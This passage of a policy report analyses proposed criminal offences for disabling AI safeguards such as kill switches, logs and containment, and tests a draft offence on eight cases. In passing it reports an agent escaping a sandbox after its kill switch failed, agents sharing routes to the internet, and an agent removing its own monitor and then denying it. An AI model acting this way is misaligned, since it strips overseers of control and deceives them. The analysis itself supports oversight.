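The federal proposals would put different agencies in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give the role to the Commerce Department, which includes the standards agency NIST and its AI testing centre. The Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, whose agency CISA has more expertise in network attacks. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Trump administration was also considering a watchdog modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator.

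Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the closest federal proposal to the offence discussed here. It would create criminal penalties for developers who "disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems", or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, according to CNBC's account in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. In that summary, "knowingly" applies only to deployment, so the bill's text will need to specify a mental element for disabling too. Khanna also wants a new agency, with independent auditors inside every frontier lab who report to it directly. They could help prove the mental element, since they would be in the building when the change was made and could question people the same day.

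No existing body has all the skills needed to investigate a violation. AI testing centres understand models but don't collect evidence for trials, while the FBI collects such evidence but has less experience with model infrastructure. A joint team seems more realistic than training either one to do everything. Britain's business committee wants a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. Keeping them separate may help the institute, because developers that give it access voluntarily might give less if it could punish them.

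US regulators generally can't prosecute crimes. They send the evidence to the Justice Department, which decides whether to charge anyone. The Kill Switch Act provides only for civil referrals to the Attorney General, so an offence added to it should come with a criminal referral power. The regulator may share evidence from a civil inquiry with prosecutors, but it shouldn't use the inquiry as a pretext for collecting criminal evidence, because a court may exclude that evidence.

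Referrals can also attract suspicion. Commerce agents spent months investigating the data-centre company Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of AI chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but lawmakers have criticised it for not acting sooner. An AI regulator could at least record when and why it referred a case, and tell Congress how many referrals led to charges.

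#### Settlements

Many criminal cases against large companies end in a settlement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and suspend it, often for three years. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises to cooperate, and prosecutors drop the charge if it keeps its promises.

Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021, admitting that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. In 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, but the department later made a second deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in 2025. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

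A settlement with an AI developer could still be useful if it brought in outside inspectors. In another dumping case, the proposed sentence for Eagle Ship Management included a $1.75 million fine and four years of probation with external audits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The chief engineer was jailed in a separate case. An AI developer might agree to similar audits of its logs, but prosecutors shouldn't let it pay to end the investigation of its managers. In Britain, these agreements are available only to organisations, only for listed offences and only with a judge's approval, so Parliament would have to add the AI offence to the list.

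### Conduct and servers abroad

Suppose an engineer in Dublin turns off logging for a model that runs on servers in Singapore and serves customers in Texas. American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a statute that doesn't mention foreign conduct might not cover her.

A statute could base jurisdiction on the location of the engineer, the servers or the customers. The servers' location is the worst choice, because a developer can quickly move a model to another country. The customers' location is better. The offence could apply whenever the model serves people in the United States, wherever someone disabled the safeguard, much as ships must have an accurate record book when they enter American ports. It should also apply to developers based in the United States, or it would not cover a dangerous model that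 they use only internally.

Proving a violation can also be difficult when the evidence is held abroad. Since 2018, US law has required cloud and communications providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it in another country. To get data from a foreign provider, prosecutors usually need help from its government, which can take months. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate outside the country "consistent with applicable law", but it wouldn't oblige foreign governments to let US agents in.

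Extradition may fail even with good evidence. Most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, usually one punishable by at least a year in prison. The two-year maximum suggested above would meet the sentencing requirement, but few countries have an equivalent offence. If the facts support it, a prosecutor might argue that the conduct also amounts to fraud or hacking. Some countries also restrict the extradition of their own citizens. Germany's constitution generally bars extraditing Germans to countries outside the EU, and several Volkswagen managers whom US prosecutors charged stayed there. The FBI arrested another manager, Oliver Schmidt, at Miami airport when he went on holiday to Florida.

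For most foreign developers, losing access to American customers is therefore a more credible threat than prison. A regulator could cut off that access through the civil tier without extraditing anyone.

### State offences and federal law

A state could create its own offence and prosecute it even if the Justice Department decided not to enforce a federal one, as it did with diesel tampering in 2026. The main risk is pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law.

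Congress hasn't settled how far to override state AI laws. A draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, for three years. The office of its co-author Lori Trahan said it would have moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the Act, though her Republican co-author hadn't agreed, Lau and colleagues report. Under the June approach, a state could lose both its logging duty and any crime that depended on it, whereas a stricter state offence would probably survive the reworked Act.

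President Trump has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered several agencies, including the Justice Department, to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI rules, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The order doesn't repeal any state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

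If Congress passes a logging duty but doesn't say whether states can make violations a crime, prosecutors and defendants in state cases will each have a Supreme Court precedent to cite. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck down a state crime of failing to carry federal immigration papers, because Congress had taken over that whole field. But in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it let a state prosecute immigrants for identity theft even though federal law covered some of the same conduct. *Arizona* would help a developer whose state simply made it a crime to breach the federal duty. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly allowing states to punish people who knowingly disable a federally required safeguard.

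## A draft offence applied to eight cases

The draft offence below is an illustration written for this report, and no legislature has considered it. It assumes that other parts of the statute define which AI systems are covered, create a regulator and a register of safeguards, and make the company pay a civil penalty whenever a safeguard stops working.

> **Disabling a required safeguard**
>
> (1) A safeguard is a control that a developer must register because it stops a covered AI system, records what the system does, or confines it.
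>
> (2) A person who lacks the regulator's permission, and knows this or is reckless about it, commits an offence if they do any of the following or order someone else to:
>
> (a) disable a safeguard, knowing that it is a safeguard and that the act will disable it;
>
> (b) start a covered system, or let one run for more than 24 hours, knowing that a safeguard is not working and having authority to stop the system or restore the safeguard;
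>
> (c) knowingly deploy a system that needs the regulator's permission.
>
> (3) Disabling a safeguard means making it fall below the regulator's performance standard by any method, including through an AI system.
>
> (4) A person does not commit an offence by doing something that:
>
> (a) is part of a test that a senior person approved in writing beforehand, with a substitute control in place;
>
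> (b) the person reasonably believes is the least dangerous way to prevent imminent death or serious injury; or
>
> (c) another law or a binding court order requires.
>
> (5) The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a five-year ban from working on covered systems. If the offence causes death, serious injury or losses above $100 million, and the person was reckless about that harm, the maximum prison term is ten years.

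The reasons for these choices are brief:

- Clause 1 relies on a register so that an engineer and a jury can check the same list.
- Clause 2(a) requires knowledge because someone who knows that a control is a safeguard can ask the regulator before changing it.
- Recklessness is enough for the lack of permission, so a manager can't rely on an approval that he suspects doesn't exist.
- Clause 2(b) covers broken safeguards as well as sabotaged ones because the public is equally exposed to both.
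- Clause 2(c) shares the rest of the text only to keep the illustration short, and a real statute would give it a section of its own.
- Clause 3 measures the result, so Congress or Parliament needn't amend it when engineers build logs differently.
- The exceptions in clause 4 cover situations in which a careful person might disable a safeguard.
- The ten-year term requires recklessness about the harm because bad luck alone shouldn't multiply a sentence by five.

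A full statute would also need exceptions for repairs, outside researchers and prompt self-reporting, but none of the eight cases depends on them.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* also sets a two-year maximum sentence for destroying required records to conceal information. This campaign group's draft of the British bill on superintelligence allows life imprisonment for developing a superintelligent system. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, where its wording may differ. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers won't support the bill but may take narrower national security measures. The five-year ban is half as long as the ten-year disqualification for individual employees in the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described in The News International's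 *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

### Savings, tests and a failed shutdown

**Case 1.** A manager switches off a required log on half of his company's machines for ten days, which saves $200,000 in storage. The log is on the register, so it is a safeguard. He has lost about 17 percent of the month's records, so he has disabled the log if the regulator's standard allows a loss of 1 percent. He had to type the log's name to confirm the change, so he knew what it was, and he never asked the regulator for permission. None of the exceptions covers saving money.

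The manager is guilty, and so is the engineer in the opening example if she knew that her log was on the register. Their guilt depends on what they knew, because clause 2 doesn't require any particular motive. If the drafter also required an intention to conceal something, as ControlAI does for destroyed records, the manager would be acquitted because he had nothing to hide.

**Case 2.** An evaluator turns off the filters that block dangerous requests, in a test that her employer has approved. She is not guilty, because filters don't stop, record or confine a model and so aren't safeguards under clause 1.

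Adding filters to clause 1 would not be enough to convict her, because the testing exception would still protect her as long as she had a substitute control. The drafter would have to forbid running a covered model without filters even in a test. ControlAI's draft is about as strict on superintelligence. A person accused of intentionally developing it can't defend himself by showing that he meant to do good or that the work was an adjunct to other research.

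**Case 3.** A developer tests its shutdown control before a release, and 40 of the model's 5,000 copies are still running when the regulator's time limit expires. An executive reads the result and orders the release anyway. She is guilty under clause 2(b) as soon as the release begins, because she has ordered someone to start a system knowing that a safeguard isn't working, and she has the authority to stop it. Clause 2(a) doesn't apply, because nobody has disabled the control. If the model then causes $150 million in losses because nobody can stop it, the test result is also evidence that she was reckless about that harm.

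Her best defence is that she thought the test was faulty and the control was fine. If the jury thinks she may honestly have believed that, it must acquit her. ControlAI's "reckless disregard" standard would make this defence harder, because the court would have to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. The standard also covers someone who failed to give the risk due consideration, which brings it close to negligence.

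The outcome depends on what the executive knew. The drafter could reverse it by limiting clause 2(b) to safeguards that someone has disabled, which would exclude those that don't work for other reasons.

OpenAI faced a similar decision after an agent got online from a training sandbox in September 2026. It took 2.5 hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed and that OpenAI paused training. Under the draft, a manager who knew about the failure and restarted the system without repairing the switch would be in the same position as the executive, if the switch was on the register.

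### Mistakes by people and by agents

**Case 4.** An engineer starts a test in an environment she believes is sealed off, but a colleague has connected it to the internet by mistake. The containment is a registered safeguard, but neither of them knows it isn't working, so neither is guilty.

Strict liability would reverse the result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict liability offences where developers' agents create systemic risks, by analogy with chemicals that leak into waterways. It expects such offences to make developers more proactive about safety, though it concedes that researchers are arguably trying already. This reasoning supports the company's civil penalty better than it supports imprisoning the engineer.

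Once she discovers the connection, she has 24 hours to close it or stop the test, if she has the authority to stop the test. She commits an offence at once if she knowingly starts another test with the connection open. Twenty-four hours is generous for containment, given that OpenAI's agent was online for only two and a half hours. A drafter could reasonably allow one hour for containment and keep 24 for logs.

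ControlAI's draft has a separate scheme to protect people who report accidents, but only if they had taken prescribed precautions.

**Case 5.** A coding agent, told to tidy up a program, deletes the function that shuts a model down. A reviewer approves the change without reading it. The function is a safeguard, but neither the reviewer nor the engineer who gave the agent its task knows or suspects that the change will disable a safeguard.

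Nobody is guilty, and the company pays the civil penalty. The outcome again depends on what the person knew. The reviewer would be guilty if a clause treated reviewers as knowing the contents of whatever they approve.

### A hospital that depends on the model

**Case 6.** A model tracks heart-monitor readings for 30 hospital patients. It also seems to be breaking into other companies' networks, which triggers an automatic shutdown. The operator blocks the shutdown for 25 minutes, until nurses can take over the monitoring.

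She knowingly disabled a safeguard without permission, so her guilt depends on the emergency exception in clause 4(b). She is not guilty if she reasonably believed that the patients were in imminent danger and that a short delay was the least dangerous way to protect them. If she could have cut off the model's access to other networks while keeping the monitors running, she may lose the exception.

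Deleting clause 4(b) would reverse the result, unless a court recognised a general defence of necessity. ControlAI's draft uses looser wording for people who disobey an emergency direction, punishing only those who do so "without reasonable excuse". A jury would probably excuse the operator under that wording, but she would have less guidance when deciding what to do.

### Downloaded models and deleted logs

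**Case 7.** A man downloads an openly released model and retrains it to answer requests it used to refuse. He runs it at home, where the law doesn't require him to get permission. Trained refusals aren't safeguards under clause 1, and the developer's logs and shutdown controls weren't part of the download. He is not guilty, because he has disabled nothing the draft protects. Adding trained refusals to clause 1 would make him guilty if he knew the law protected them.

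The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, has a similar limit. It applies to companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. When updating the definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how developers make weights available, but the bill doesn't specify what effect that should have.

**Case 8.** A developer's software deletes logs after seven months to protect customers' privacy. The law requires the developer to keep them for six months. Nobody is guilty, because the logs met the regulator's standard for as long as the law required. If the software deleted logs after three months, anyone who set that schedule knowing the required period would be guilty, unless privacy law required the deletion.

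A ban on deleting logs without the regulator's consent would reverse the result, but it would also mean keeping personal data indefinitely. ControlAI's draft better handles the occasional log that matters in month eight by letting the government issue a preservation notice for particular records. Ignoring a notice without reasonable excuse would carry up to two years in prison.

Even a preservation notice wouldn't save records that nobody knows are important. In July 2026, OpenAI's security team rebuilt a piece of internal software that agents had destabilised. OpenAI says the rebuild cleared, as a side effect, the message board where the agents had shared ways to reach the internet. The draft wouldn't make that a crime, since no developer would have registered a message board that its agents had improvised.

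| Case | Result | Deciding element | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging off to save money | Guilty | Knowledge, whatever the motive | Require an intention to conceal |
| 2. Filters off in an approved test | Not guilty | Filters aren't safeguards | Forbid running a model without filters, even in tests |
| 3. Release after a failed shutdown test | Guilty | Knowledge that the control didn't work | Limit clause 2(b) to safeguards that someone disabled |
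| 4. Test connected to the internet by mistake | Not guilty | No knowledge | Impose strict liability |
| 5. Agent removes a shutdown function, reviewer approves it unread | Nobody guilty | No knowledge | Treat reviewers as knowing what they approve |
| 6. Shutdown blocked to protect a hospital | Not guilty if her belief was reasonable | Emergency exception | Delete the exception |
| 7. Outsider strips an open model's refusals | Not guilty | Refusals aren't safeguards | Add trained refusals to clause 1 |
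| 8. Logs deleted on a privacy schedule | Not guilty | The log met its standard | Forbid deletion without the regulator's consent |

### Where the wording fails

The draft handles the unread approval, the hospital and the downloaded model badly.

In the unread-approval case, a powerful model has lost its shutdown function and no one has committed a crime. But treating reviewers as knowing what they approve would convict people whom an agent had misled. In October 2026, a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days earlier, another agent had switched off security alerts because it had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app. OpenAI couldn't yet explain either agent's behaviour, so it seems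 harsh to expect a busy reviewer to have predicted it.

A recklessness standard doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone who approves changes without reading them knows that one might remove a safeguard. If that general awareness is enough, nearly every such reviewer who lets through the removal of a safeguard is guilty, but if the reviewer must have been aware of a risk in that particular change, almost none are.

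ControlAI's draft instead makes individuals liable for offences to which they contributed, unless they can show that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps. A reviewer assigned more code than he has time to read could rarely show that he took all reasonable steps, so he would be convicted for a workload that his manager set. The typed confirmation suggested earlier would do more good, provided that the agent can't complete or remove that step itself. That requires a rule about the developer's software, however the offence is worded.

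The hospital operator can see 30 patients but not the networks that the model may be attacking. If one of those networks belongs to another hospital, her 25 minutes could cause more deaths than they prevent. Clause 4(b) still acquits her if her belief was reasonable given what she knew, so someone who can see only one group at risk can override a control that protects another. A test based on the actual danger would convict her for facts she could not have learned in time, and the next operator might then let the heart monitors shut down for fear of conviction. The law could require her to call someone who can see both dangers, but the patients may not survive the delay. Only a backup arranged beforehand would spare her from choosing between the two groups.

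The man with the downloaded model may be more dangerous than anyone else in the eight cases, because he can give criminals a capable model with its refusals removed. A law protecting trained refusals would cover him, but it would also cover many people who retrain models for ordinary reasons. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining a model even on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The knowledge requirement would protect people who didn't realise this. But once the finding became well known, a company that retrained a model to answer customers' billing questions could no longer be sure of that protection.

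Enforcement would also be difficult, because the police can't inspect every home computer with a copy of the weights and the man may live abroad. ControlAI's draft, for instance, doesn't apply to activities wholly outside the United Kingdom. The original release is therefore the easiest point to control.
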